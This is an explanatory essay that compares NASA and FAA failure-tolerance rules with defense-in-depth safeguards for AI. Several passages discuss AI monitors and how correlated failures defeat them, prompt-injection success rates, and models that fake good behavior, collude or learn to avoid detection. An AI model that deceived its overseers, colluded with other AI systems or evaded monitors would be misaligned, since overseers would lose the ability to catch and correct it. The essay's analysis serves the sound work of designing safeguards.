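# NASA's failure tolerance rules and redundant safeguards for AI systems

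## What NASA and aviation rules require when parts fail

Failure tolerance is the ability of a system to perform a function or keep a hazard under control after a stated number of failures. Safety rules for spacecraft and airliners usually express it as the number of failures, either one or any combination of two, that must not cause a death. Writers on AI safety similarly argue for defense in depth, which means surrounding an AI system with several safeguards (safety training, a monitor, a human who approves actions) so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Some of these writers use aerospace as a model. But the aerospace rules have conditions that this number leaves out, and NASA has rewritten its rules several times and cancelled one of the documents that contained the two-failure rule.

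*NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023), the agency's standard for spacecraft with people aboard, defines a failure as the inability of a system or part to perform its required function within specified limits. Human-rating is NASA's process for certifying that a space system is fit to carry people. Older documents often use "fault tolerance" for what newer ones call "failure tolerance".

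A system is fail-operational if it still does its job after a failure, and fail-safe if it remains harmless after a failure, even if it stops working. For example, a lift that clamps itself to its rails when the cable snaps is fail-safe, although it can no longer move. An inhibit is a design feature that prevents a hazardous event from happening by accident or without authorization, such as a switch that must close before a rocket motor can ignite.

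### Losing one string at a time

Suppose three computers steer a vehicle, each with its own sensor and wiring. Engineers call each computer, together with its sensor and wiring, a string. Each string computes a steering command, and the vehicle uses the middle value.

String A breaks and starts sending nonsense. B and C still agree, so the middle value stays sensible and a simple comparison identifies A as the faulty string. The vehicle keeps operating, which makes it fail-operational for this failure. Then B breaks. The two remaining strings disagree, so the controller can detect a fault but can't tell from the comparison which string is right. If the vehicle is a rover on a flat plain, the controller can cut the motors and wait for help, which makes the system fail-safe. A glider returning from orbit can't safely shut down, so a person or another system has to pick the good string quickly.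 If C then breaks too, the glider is lost.

So the number of failures that three strings can tolerate depends on whether the machine has a safe state to fall back on.

### The Space Shuttle

*Space Shuttle Avionics System* (Hanaway and Moorehead, 1989) describes how NASA chose the electronics for the Shuttle, which landed as a glider. The chapter *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements* gives the rule, known as fail-operational/fail-safe. After any single failure, the electronics had to remain fully able to fly the mission (fail-operational). After any two, the mission could be abandoned, but the electronics still had to be fully able to bring the craft back to a runway (fail-safe).

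Earlier capsules had managed with crude backups because a parachute landing in the ocean requires little computing. The Shuttle landed on a runway without power, and its airframe was too unstable for a pilot to fly without constant computer help, so a backup with degraded performance could not have landed it safely. A false command that drove a control surface to its limit could break the vehicle in as little as 10 to 400 milliseconds, depending on the phase of flight, which is too fast for a crew to react. NASA therefore fed several independently computed commands into each hydraulic actuator, where the good ones physically overpowered a bad one.

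How many strings does such a rule take? Boykin, Thibodeau and Schneider, in *Evolution of Shuttle Avionics Redundancy Management/Fault Tolerance*, compare three answers.

| Strings | First failure | Second failure | Price or weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | The other four outvote it | Three good strings outvote two bad ones | Weight, wiring and cost |
| Four | Software has to find the bad string and drop it | The middle value of the remaining three still works | Two failures so close together that the software has not yet dropped the first |
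| Three | Comparison with the other two exposes it | Two strings disagree, and self-tests, plausibility checks or the crew must choose | A wrong choice |

NASA never seriously considered five strings for the Shuttle, because of the weight and cost. It used four for much of the electronics and three for some of it, including the inertial measurement units that track the craft's motion. NASA found that the system could not isolate about 0.7% of second faults in those units, and that about 0.15% could lead it to select the failed unit.

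The four-string design also had a flaw. Rate gyros measure how fast a craft is turning, and a broken one may simply read zero. On a steady craft the good gyros also read close to zero, so the software could not detect the dead one. The original software took the middle value of three active gyros and held the fourth in reserve. If two of the active gyros were dead, the middle value was always zero, so the autopilot would register no rotation even as the craft began to tumble. As the one good gyro's reading climbed, the software would flag that gyro as faulty, swap in the healthy reserve and reject it in the same way. Engineers recognized the problem only once they had finished hardware and system models to test against. They wrote a filter that used all four gyros, found that with two dead gyros it could quadruple the use of thruster propellant, and replaced it with another. Boykin and colleagues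 wonder whether a fifth string might have been cheaper.

The paper counts some 255 officially documented exceptions to the fail-operational/fail-safe rule in the Orbiter's electronics alone. Trying to follow the rule also produced about 700 pages of crew malfunction procedures, because engineers had to analyze every pair of failures, however unlikely. Donald Slayton, the former astronaut who managed the orbital flight tests, wanted instead to ignore any combination of failures below a set probability. The paper concedes that choosing the threshold and calculating the probabilities would have been hard, but Slayton could point to the Saturn 5 rocket as a success for that approach.

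### The two-failure rule for everything except crewed craft

NASA's general safety directive, NPR 8715.3, fell between the two. (An NPR is a NASA Procedural Requirement, binding on the agency's own staff.) Revision C set out the rule (NASA, 2008), and revision D kept its core in paragraphs 1.7.2 and 1.7.3 (NASA, 2017).

Under those paragraphs, a project first tries to verify high reliability by analysis, using accepted data and including the uncertainties. The limits on the number of failures apply only if it cannot do so. In that case, no combination of two failures or operator errors may result in loss of life, and the project must guard against any single failure or error that could cause injury or damage the system.

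According to a note in the directive, the failure tolerance rules in NPR 8715.3 apply to all systems except human space systems, which a separate document, NPR 8705.2, covers. The rules therefore mainly protect the lives of technicians, ground crews and the public, rather than astronauts.

The wording also differs from the Shuttle's. Both revisions describe two-failure tolerance as "fail-safe, fail-safe as a minimum". An uncrewed system must remain harmless after a first and a second failure, but it need not keep working after the first. Designers who want the mission to continue may exceed this minimum. Revision C let a project request relief by showing that two-failure tolerance was technically infeasible, or that it had designed and certified the system to approved consensus standards. It also accepted escape, abort and rescue as valid means of preventing loss of life in systems that people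 operate. By December 2021, NASA had removed both provisions from revision D.

Under the same condition about unverified reliability, paragraph 1.7.3 requires three inhibits for an operation that could kill someone and two for one that could injure someone or lose the mission. If three switches in series block an ignition current, two can fail closed and the third still blocks it, so three inhibits again allow for two failures. If each switch fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, all three fail with probability *p*³, so switches that each fail one time in a hundred would cause an accident one time in a million. NASA required projects to verify that independence under operating conditions because the calculation depends on it.

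Inhibits have a drawback that spare strings do not. Each switch can also stick open, and if the probability of that is a small number *q*, three in a row will block a wanted ignition with a probability of roughly 3*q*. Hanaway and Moorehead describe how the Shuttle's booster ignition and separation had to happen within milliseconds of the right moment and had to be impossible at any other time.

NPR 8715.3D is no longer in force. NASA replaced it with revision E, *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), which has the same effective date as revision D, 16 December 2021. Revision E is seven pages long and keeps only the procedure for asking to be excused from a requirement, so it no longer includes the two-failure rule or the three inhibits. NASA now refers projects to its payload risk classification for the success of robotic missions, and to handbooks and outside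 standards such as the US military's MIL-STD-882 for safety analysis. NASA's list of directives at the end of May 2026 gives revision E an expiry date of 21 December 2026.

### Crewed spacecraft from 1998 to 2008

Since 2003, NASA's failure tolerance rule for crewed spacecraft has mainly shifted from requiring that systems tolerate a fixed number of failures towards relying on analysis. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a set of NASA slides from 2011, shows the successive versions side by side.

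In 1998 NASA's Johnson Space Center wanted every system essential to crew safety to be two-fault tolerant. Where that was impractical, no single failure was allowed to cause the loss of the crew. The wording of the first edition of NPR 8705.2, in 2003, omitted that exception. No two failures were to result in death or permanent disability. The 2005 revision kept the ban but let projects argue for exclusions, for example where extra tolerance was impractical or no longer reduced the risk. In 2008 NASA changed the rule to require that a crewed system tolerate at least one failure, with an integrated design and safety analysis to determine whether it needed to tolerate more.

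Two vehicle programs created pressure for the change. The Orbital Space Plane, a crew craft that NASA planned in the early 2000s, would have launched on Delta IV or Atlas V rockets, which were commercial and, unlike the Saturn V and the Shuttle, not built exclusively for human flights. Engineers on Constellation, the later program to return astronauts to the Moon with the Orion capsule and the Ares launcher, read the 2005 rule very strictly. Orion already had weight problems, and separate three-string and four-string systems, each designed in isolation, made them worse.

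NASA also had launcher data, in which reliability improved markedly with one level of failure tolerance but very little more with a second. The slides don't give the figures, so it is hard to know how strong this evidence is. Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. If a string fails on one flight in a hundred, a single independent spare cuts the chance of losing the function to one in ten thousand. A second spare can remove at most that remaining one in ten thousand, which is tiny compared with the risks from engines and structure that spare strings don't reduce. Common cause failure, the loss of several redundant parts from one shared cause, would shrink the gain further.

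NASA still did not rely on probabilities alone. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* reports NASA's position that some fixed requirements remained appropriate because nobody could validate an analysis based purely on reliability. This is close to the reasoning behind NPR 8715.3, and it is a fair answer to Slayton.

Orion's engineers then started again from single-failure tolerance and added redundancy where the mission or the reliability goals required it. Key high-risk systems, including the avionics, ended up with two-failure tolerance, as the old rule had required. In critical systems that tolerated only one failure, the engineers cross-strapped the strings, wiring them so that parts of one could serve another and the system could still operate in a degraded way after a second failure.

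NASA loosened its rules on human error in the same way. In 2003 it required protection against any two errors, or one error combined with one failure. Its Crew Office objected that some of this protection had been overbearing on the International Space Station and had done little for safety, because guarding against every kind of mistake made the system more complicated and other mistakes more likely. NASA narrowed the rule to inadvertent actions in 2005, and in 2008 it required protection against at least one such action.

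### The standard for crewed craft now

In December 2023 NASA moved these technical requirements, unchanged, from NPR 8705.2 to the human-rating standard, NASA-STD-8719.29. Paragraph 4.3.1 requires "at least single failure tolerance to catastrophic events". A catastrophic event is one that kills or permanently disables someone aboard, or an unplanned loss of a major part of the craft that could do so. The analysis still determines the level of failure tolerance above this minimum and whether to use similar redundancy (copies of one design) or dissimilar redundancy (a different design that does the same job).

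NASA does not require failure tolerance for the primary structure, pressure vessel walls and pressurized lines, since a spacecraft cannot carry a spare hull, provided that engineers control the danger through approved standards and safety margins. Other hazards, such as radiation and micrometeoroids, can qualify for the same exemption if NASA's independent technical authorities agree, along with the director of the Johnson Space Center, who accepts the risk for the crew.

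Emergency equipment does not count towards a system's failure tolerance. A fire extinguisher may save the crew, but the fire can overwhelm it, and the hazardous situation has already occurred by the time anyone uses it. Pressure suits and systems used only in launch aborts don't count either. NASA had excluded emergency systems since 2003, but the 2005 text still allowed engineers to count an ascent abort, and the Ares avionics had either three or four strings depending on whether they did. The 2008 revision ruled this out. An abort that pulls the crew away from an exploding rocket does not prevent the explosion. Ending a mission early with the craft's normal systems, however, may count.

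Two further clauses require the craft to survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator, including an operator in a control center, and to do so even when any one part of the system has already failed. So although the basic requirement is to tolerate one failure, the minimum also covers one failure combined with one operator mistake.

In a note to paragraph 4.3.1, NASA warns that "redundancy alone does not meet the intent of this requirement". Copies of one design can all fail together in conditions that nobody foresaw, and different designs can still fail together if their cables run through the same duct and it is damaged. NASA also requires probability targets for the loss of a crew, but adds that meeting them does not by itself establish that a spacecraft is safe. NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (2024) describes the evidence that reviewers of a spacecraft's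 electronics design should see. This evidence includes a failure hypothesis, which is an explicit statement of what kinds of failure, and how many, the designers assume will occur.

The 2023 text seems to be current, because NASA's software engineering handbook listed only the original version of paragraph 4.3.1 in May 2026. In its guidance, NASA applies the requirement to the whole system, including automation and software. NASA will probably revise the text at some point, because it deferred many of its own experts' comments to a later edition. NPR 8705.2C, which still governs the certification process, had a printed expiry date of 10 July 2025 but remained on the directives list in May 2026.

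### The airliner rule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, requires manufacturers to meet both a failure count and a probability limit, whereas under NPR 8715.3 a good enough analysis could take the place of the count. The FAA amended its rule on aircraft systems, section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in 2024. Under the amended text, a catastrophic failure condition, roughly one that would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane, must not result from any single failure, however rare. It must also be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. The guidance excludes sabotage from the events that a manufacturer has to consider.

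The amendment also limits latent failures, which are failures that stay hidden. Suppose either of two valves can shut off a fuel leak, but one has been stuck for months without anyone noticing. The airplane is designed to tolerate one failure, but it is already one failure away from a fire. The Shuttle was similarly vulnerable with an undetected failed gyro. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical, or at least to shorten the time they can stay hidden.

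Where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show three things. First, adding more fault tolerance must be impractical. Second, if any one hidden failure is already present, the chance of catastrophe must still be "remote", meaning no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. Third, the hidden failures that could combine with any given visible failure must have a total probability of no more than one in a thousand. Multiplying the two numerical limits gives one catastrophe per 100 million flight hours, which is ten times the one-in-a-billion target, so a design that only just meets both limits still fails the overall test.

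## Three views on using the aerospace approach for AI

Writers on AI rarely, if ever, cite NASA's two-failure rule. They usually cite nuclear power, cybersecurity or the Swiss cheese model as a precedent. The psychologist James Reason devised the Swiss cheese model to explain accidents. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

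*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) takes defense in depth from nuclear regulators and cybersecurity, and mentions the Swiss cheese model as aviation's version of the idea. The model is looser than NASA's rule because it doesn't specify how many layers of defense are needed or what counts as a layer. NASA sets the number of failures that crewed spacecraft must tolerate and does not count emergency equipment towards it.

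Some people would combine whatever safeguards they have. Others think combining safeguards helps only if they fail under different conditions, and a few think redundancy helps little without the engineering that normally comes before it.

### Stacking imperfect safeguards

The argument for stacking safeguards is that no single one is good enough. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker crafts text to get a model past its safeguards. In developers' own figures for models released up to mid-2025, skilled attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would have only about a 7% chance of success, so a safeguard that stops most attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

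Bengio and colleagues illustrate the remedy as four slices of Swiss cheese, each representing a layer of defense. Suppose someone wants a chatbot's help with making a poison. Training may have taught the model to refuse. If a clever prompt defeats the training, a filter may block the answer, and if the filter misses it, monitoring after release may reveal the misuse. The last slice is society's ability to withstand the harm or recover from it. NASA would not count that slice, just as it doesn't count a fire extinguisher, because both limit the damage after prevention has failed.

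The leading developers have adopted this view. Dung and Mai (2026) report in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that OpenAI lists defense in depth among the core principles of its safety work, and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. Foom, a science journalism site, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft have also published documents committing them to it. Bengio and colleagues write that by late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all added security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Unlike the FAA's rules for airliners, however, developers' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk.

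The comments on John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Godzilla Strategies* contain the most explicit defense of stacking in terms of fault tolerance. Wentworth compares using one AI to oversee another with asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. People want an AI overseer because they can't spot the problems themselves, so if the overseer fails, nobody notices and the error is unrecoverable.

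One commenter replied that the same argument would condemn ordinary computers, since engineers use one computer to watch another all the time. A watchdog chip restarts a phone that has frozen. A simple program checks the route that a complicated one has planned, and a tiny processor on the power line can switch off a large system that is going wrong. The commenter then imagined an AI called Foo that makes plans, and a second one, Bar, whose only job is to detect a bad plan and report it. Harm requires Foo to fail and Bar to miss the failure, so

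P(harm) = P(Foo fails) × P(Bar fails).

If Foo produces a dangerous plan one time in a hundred and Bar misses one in ten of those plans, a dangerous plan gets past Bar one time in a thousand. Bar's task is narrow, so its designers can make it more reliable than Foo. They can also build the system so that Bar's failure alone does not affect it. The commenter calls such a system one-fault tolerant.

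That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because Bar can also fail by raising false alarms. If an alarm stops Foo, the work stops too. The pair is then fail-safe but not fail-operational. This is fine for a coding assistant but much less so for an AI running a power grid.

Another commenter, who works on data storage, suggested that the overseer's only output should be whether to shut the other AI down. An overseer like that can't go out of control and cause havoc itself, and if it misses a problem, people are no worse off than without it. But the commenter admitted that people might take more risks because they trust the overseer, and that if developers retrain the AI every time the overseer catches it, they may teach it to avoid detection.

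The main reply is that multiplying the two failure probabilities works only if Bar is no more likely to fail when Foo has failed. The first commenter had said that the two probabilities can be related but don't have to be. A third pointed out that independence is often doubtful even for hardware. Disk arrays survive the loss of a drive by storing extra data on the others, but drives from one batch tend to fail together, and rebuilding the lost data strains the remaining drives, so engineers add margin. The same commenter thought that an AI steering towards bad outcomes is more like an attacker than a worn-out disk, which makes it a problem for security engineering.

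Wentworth himself answered that data storage rests on a proven theory, which engineers can use to calculate exactly how many errors a given code can detect and correct. Nobody has such a theory for AI. Wentworth expected the failures of many opaque AI monitors to be highly correlated, because a single change in how the monitored system thinks could make them all fail at once, even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. An extra safeguard also reduces risk only if it doesn't add ways to fail. But Wentworth objected mainly to AI oversight as the *primary* protection, and accepted that it could be part of a plan that had already solved the hard parts by other means, such as very good tools for reading a model's internal workings.

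The commenters are right that engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts, which answers the broad version of Wentworth's claim but not the narrower one. The benefit of an AI monitor depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the system it watches, and neither side had a figure for this.

### Choosing safeguards that fail under different conditions

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. According to Ee and colleagues, one of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Ee and colleagues use the accident to warn against relying on too few layers of protection, but it equally shows the danger of relying on layers that one event can disable together.

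Dung, who works in philosophy, and Mai, who works in machine learning, give a numerical example of this in their October 2025 preprint. Suppose there are ten safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, and harm requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all ten fail whenever one does, the chance is one in ten. A single safeguard that failed one time in a hundred would then be ten times safer than all ten together.

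A weaker safeguard can add more protection than a stronger one if its failures overlap less with those of the existing safeguard. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails only 5% of the time, but always when the first also fails, reduces the chance that both fail to 5%. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, reduces it to 2%. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favor techniques with unusual weaknesses over techniques that fail less often.

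They then compare seven ways of making AI systems safe:

- **RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback): people rate a model's answers, and training steers it towards the ones they rate highly.
- **RLAIF**: another AI does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training**: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
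- **Debate**: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering**: researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
- **Scientist AI**: a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals.
- **Iterated amplification**: a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

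The published table checks each technique against seven conditions. "At risk" means that the condition creates a non-negligible chance of failure.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds | At risk | At risk |
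| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behavior | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds | At risk | Holds | Holds |
| AI systems collude | Holds | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehavior | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds | Holds | Holds |
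| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Lessons from safety training carry over dangerously to new situations | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds | At risk |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are all at risk in the same five conditions, so if a developer combined them, any one of those conditions could defeat all three layers. They are cheap because they fit the way companies already build models, which is to train on a huge body of data and then shape the result with examples and feedback, but they also inherit the weaknesses of that process. All three need a supervisor who can tell good work from bad, which becomes harder as the model overtakes the supervisor. RLHF avoids the risk of collusion only because people give the feedback directly.

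Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because each can make up for the other's weaknesses. A model that fakes good behavior might fool researchers who inspect its internals, but in a debate its opponent has an incentive to expose it. Debaters might collude or make arguments the judge can't follow, but representation engineering doesn't need an opponent or a judge. According to the table, the combination leaves only one condition uncovered, the dangerous carry-over from safety training.

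That is good coverage but little redundancy, because in each of the other six conditions the table shows only one of the two techniques clearly holding up. Both techniques are at risk if models fake good behavior and also collude, and a model that fakes good behavior seems more likely to collude. NASA's old rule for crewed spacecraft guarded against such combinations by covering any two failures. It is also unclear whether the two techniques can be used together. Debate in its original form assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its good behavior in one process, and Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system trained that way.

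The published text still disagrees with the table in three places. According to the text, the AIs working on parts of a task in iterated amplification might deceive people or collude, but the table shows the technique working under both conditions. The text lists extreme ability as a failure mode for Scientist AI, while the table marks it "unclear". In their closing discussion, Dung and Mai omit dangerous carry-over from the weaknesses of representation engineering, although their detailed analysis and the table both include it. This omission matters most because it makes the recommended pair look more complete than it is.

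Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It is theoretical, with no experiments, and their table of conditions doesn't measure how strongly failures are correlated. They also leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, which make up much of what developers combine. Their argument is therefore strongest against a developer who relies on several kinds of feedback training, and it leaves open whether a filter or a human approver would fail in the same cases as the training.

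People who favor stacking can also reply, as the storage engineer did in a comment under Wentworth's essay, that safeguards need not be fully independent. Any safeguard that sometimes works when the rest have failed lowers the risk, as long as it does no harm itself. Dung and Mai don't deny this. They complain, as Dung told Foom, that there has been little systematic thinking about what defense in depth requires. That describes the practice fairly, although Ee and colleagues had already called for independent measures in 2023.

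*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will behave, offers a more concrete standard. Safeguards should draw on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component can't defeat every safeguard. An alarm must also reach something with the power to act while there is still time. A monitor that receives the same inputs as the system it watches, runs on the same model and can only report problems would fail every part of this standard.

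### Redundancy needs the engineering that comes before it

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that people worried about extinction from AI were making a terrible mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 he said he wanted a specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long, of how an AI should behave in each area of use and what margin of error was acceptable.

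Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could do anything a very capable person can. From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He saw their methods firsthand but doesn't claim to be an expert in them.

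As he describes it, the engineers begin with an exact account of what the device must do in every situation that matters. They also know the environment it will face, including temperatures, vibration, radiation and people trying to break it. Next they build models that predict the performance of the whole device from the properties of its parts. They usually account for redundancy at this stage, because the models include the chance that a part will fail and what would follow. The engineers then test the device and compare the measurements with the predictions to find anything the models left out. Even if the device passes the test, the measurements have to match the predictions.

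Byrnes thinks the aerospace approach fails for AI at the first step, specifying correct operation. Suppose someone wants an AGI to do what Jeff Bezos did and build an enormous company from nothing. In 1994 nobody could have written down what Bezos should do each day, because much of the business he would later run did not exist yet. An AGI would be valuable because it could do work that nobody knew how to specify. But without a specification of correct operation, it is hard to say what counts as a failure, let alone how many failures the system should tolerate.

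Byrnes anticipates the objection that the specification could list what the AI must *not* do, such as break the law. He answers that a capable AI would find loopholes in any list it followed to the letter. An AI that reliably followed the spirit of a list would need only one item, roughly "don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to build such an AI or prove that they have built one.

Despite all this, Byrnes regards the aerospace engineers' methods as the bare minimum for AGI. The solar probe's instrument had to work the first time it entered the corona, and the first AGIs with a real chance to seize power will also have to behave well the first time. The specification would presumably have to describe the AI's motives rather than its actions. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to achieve this.

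NASA's practice only partly fits Byrnes's account. Under NPR 8715.3, a project had to tolerate two failures only if it could not verify high reliability by analysis, so the extra layers also protected against gaps in the project's knowledge. That supports people who want to add layers of safeguards before understanding them. But NASA knew what each system was for, and it required projects to verify that their inhibits were independent. The Shuttle's rate gyros are a better example for Byrnes, because engineers discovered the flaw in the gyros' redundancy only through testing.

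Several commenters thought Byrnes had set too high a standard. One proposed aiming for very high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate per model response against certain kinds of hacking. Vehicle engineers do useful work without solving every social problem that cars cause.

Byrnes replied that the problem was distribution shift, meaning that the conditions of use differ systematically from the conditions of the tests. A car might be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h and useless at high speed in cold rain. This can happen to a single car, so it has nothing to do with the complexity of traffic. Engineers can handle such a shift only if they understand the machine well enough to predict how it will behave in the new conditions. He accepted that language models can be very reliable at a specific task in a specific setting, but said that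 they sometimes go badly wrong in strange situations and that years of work had not produced one that nobody could trick into breaking its rules.

He also does not think that gradual progress closes the gap. If physicists feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing one at a tenth of the yield, then one at two tenths, and so on, would not reassure them. This is his strongest point against relying on a good safety record, but it assumes a future in which millions of AIs reshape the world largely unsupervised. For a system that works in conditions close to those of its tests, such as one that writes software inside a sealed environment, the narrow-task commenter has the better case.

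Another commenter questioned the image of a single AI Bezos, arguing that developers will run a whole data center full of AIs. If 99.9% of them behave well, the problem becomes the familiar one of building a reliable institution out of unreliable members. Developers can then use redundancy in a way they can't with one AI. The commenter acknowledged that somebody must still check whoever does the monitoring.

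Whether outvoting works also depends on what the 99.9% means. If one AI in a thousand is bad, the rest can outvote it. But the commenter also considered the case in which every AI behaves well 99.9% of the time. Copies of one model have the same training, so a situation that makes one misbehave may make them all misbehave, leaving none to outvote them. NASA warns about identical spares for the same reason.

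A third suggestion was to apply high-reliability engineering to the parts that engineers understand. Although nobody can specify everything an AGI should do, engineers can specify a switch, isolated from any network, that cuts the power to its data center. They know what the switch must do and under what conditions, and they can test it at full scale. The switch itself therefore meets most of Byrnes's requirements, though someone still has to recognize when to use it.

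## Whether redundant safeguards fail independently

Dung and Mai's ten safeguards failed either independently or all together. Most real backups fall somewhere in between, and reliability engineers use a simple model, the beta-factor model, to estimate how much protection is lost as a result. In this model, a share β (beta) of each part's failures comes from causes that affect every part at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect only that part. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and improper maintenance among the typical shared causes.

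### What a shared cause costs

If each layer fails with probability Q, the chance that all n layers fail is roughly

P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

The first term doesn't contain n, so extra layers can't reduce it. Suppose each layer fails one time in a hundred and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, so Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1. (This β is only an illustration. Nobody measured it on real safeguards.)

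| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

With three layers, the shared cause makes total failure about a thousand times more likely than the one in a million expected if the layers failed independently. The second layer is still well worth having, because it cuts the risk ninefold. The third lowers the probability of total failure by less than one in ten thousand, and the fourth by almost nothing. Halving β at that point would reduce the risk far more, by half. NASA's finding that launchers gained little from a second level of failure tolerance fits this pattern.

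The model is crude. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every part in the group. A shared weakness might instead make each safeguard somewhat more likely to fail in the same situations. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses an older theory of software failure by Eckhardt and Lee to describe this for AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. Let b be the chance that the writer makes a certain kind of mistake in a given situation, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all situations, the chance that a mistake gets through is

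P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

E means the average. The covariance, Cov, is positive if b and t tend to be high in the same situations. Simply multiplying the two failure rates leaves out the covariance.

For example, suppose one situation in ten is hard, and each layer fails in a tenth of the hard situations and never in the easy ones. Each layer then fails 1% of the time. Two layers both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is ten times the figure for independence and close to the beta-factor result. But here a third layer cuts the risk to 0.0001 and a fourth to 0.00001. So two developers could measure nearly the same joint failure rate for two safeguards, yet a third safeguard could cut the risk tenfold for one developer and not at all for the other.

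### How NASA handles shared causes

NPR 8715.3 required checks for independence, and NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*, a set of slides on probabilistic risk assessment, shows why with an example of two valves on redundant lines. If the valves are similar in design and manufacture and have the same workload and environment, they are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates suggest. For crewed spacecraft, NASA wants the evidence for the electronics to include an analysis of common cause failures. NASA's definition of common causes includes single events, design defects and any other violation of the assumption that parts fail independently.

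Software makes the problem worse because the copies are identical. Every computer runs the same program, so an unexpected condition such as a division by zero can make them all go wrong at the same moment or in a cascade. *HR-31*, a page in NASA's software engineering handbook, calls this a common mode failure. The voting described earlier can't help, because no single computer stands out as the faulty one. The crew may have to restart the computers, which could take longer than they have.

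NASA ranks the possible remedies by effectiveness:

1. **Tolerate the failure.** The craft has some other way to control the hazard, such as different software for the vital functions, a limited mode that is still safe, or controls that let the crew bypass the software.
2. **Recover in time.** The computers reboot, or a backup takes over, before the hazard becomes a catastrophe. NASA wants such a backup to have separate requirements and no shared code.
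3. **Accept the risk.** The project files a non-compliance report and asks for a variance for each specific hazard. NASA doesn't approve blanket requests.

The first two remedies both satisfy the failure tolerance requirement, so a system with no redundancy can count as failure tolerant if it recovers quickly enough. Careful coding is mandatory whichever remedy the project chooses, but does not count as failure tolerance.

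NASA also warns about backups that only look separate. If a crew member takes manual control through part of the same software that is malfunctioning, the override may fail too. Similarly, human approval of an AI's actions may fail as a safeguard if the person reads only the AI's own summary of them.

The Shuttle had a better backup. Four of its computers ran the same flight software, and engineers worried that one error could make all four fail. According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, NASA added a fifth computer that the crew could switch to, with independently written code for ascent and reentry. In 2003 NASA began requiring independently developed, redundant software for controlling a crewed craft in such phases of flight.

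The commercial rockets for the Orbital Space Plane had no such backup, so that program argued for alternatives. One was Boeing's approach on the 777 airliner, which used different compilers to translate the same code into instructions for different processors. This protects against a faulty compiler or processor, but not against a mistake in the original code. NASA allowed alternatives of this kind in 2005, and in 2008 it stopped treating redundant flight software as an absolute requirement.

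Constellation's engineers made opposite choices for their two vehicles. They decided against backup flight software for the Ares launcher because, given the short flight, the size and complexity of the code, and the coding methods, they judged the risk too low to justify the expense. For the Orion capsule, they wanted a backup with different hardware and software. It would cover ascent, entry and some maneuvers in orbit, when the crew couldn't wait for the main software to recover, and would do only enough to get them through the crisis. They also planned manual controls so the crew could breathe, communicate and manage critical power without any computer.

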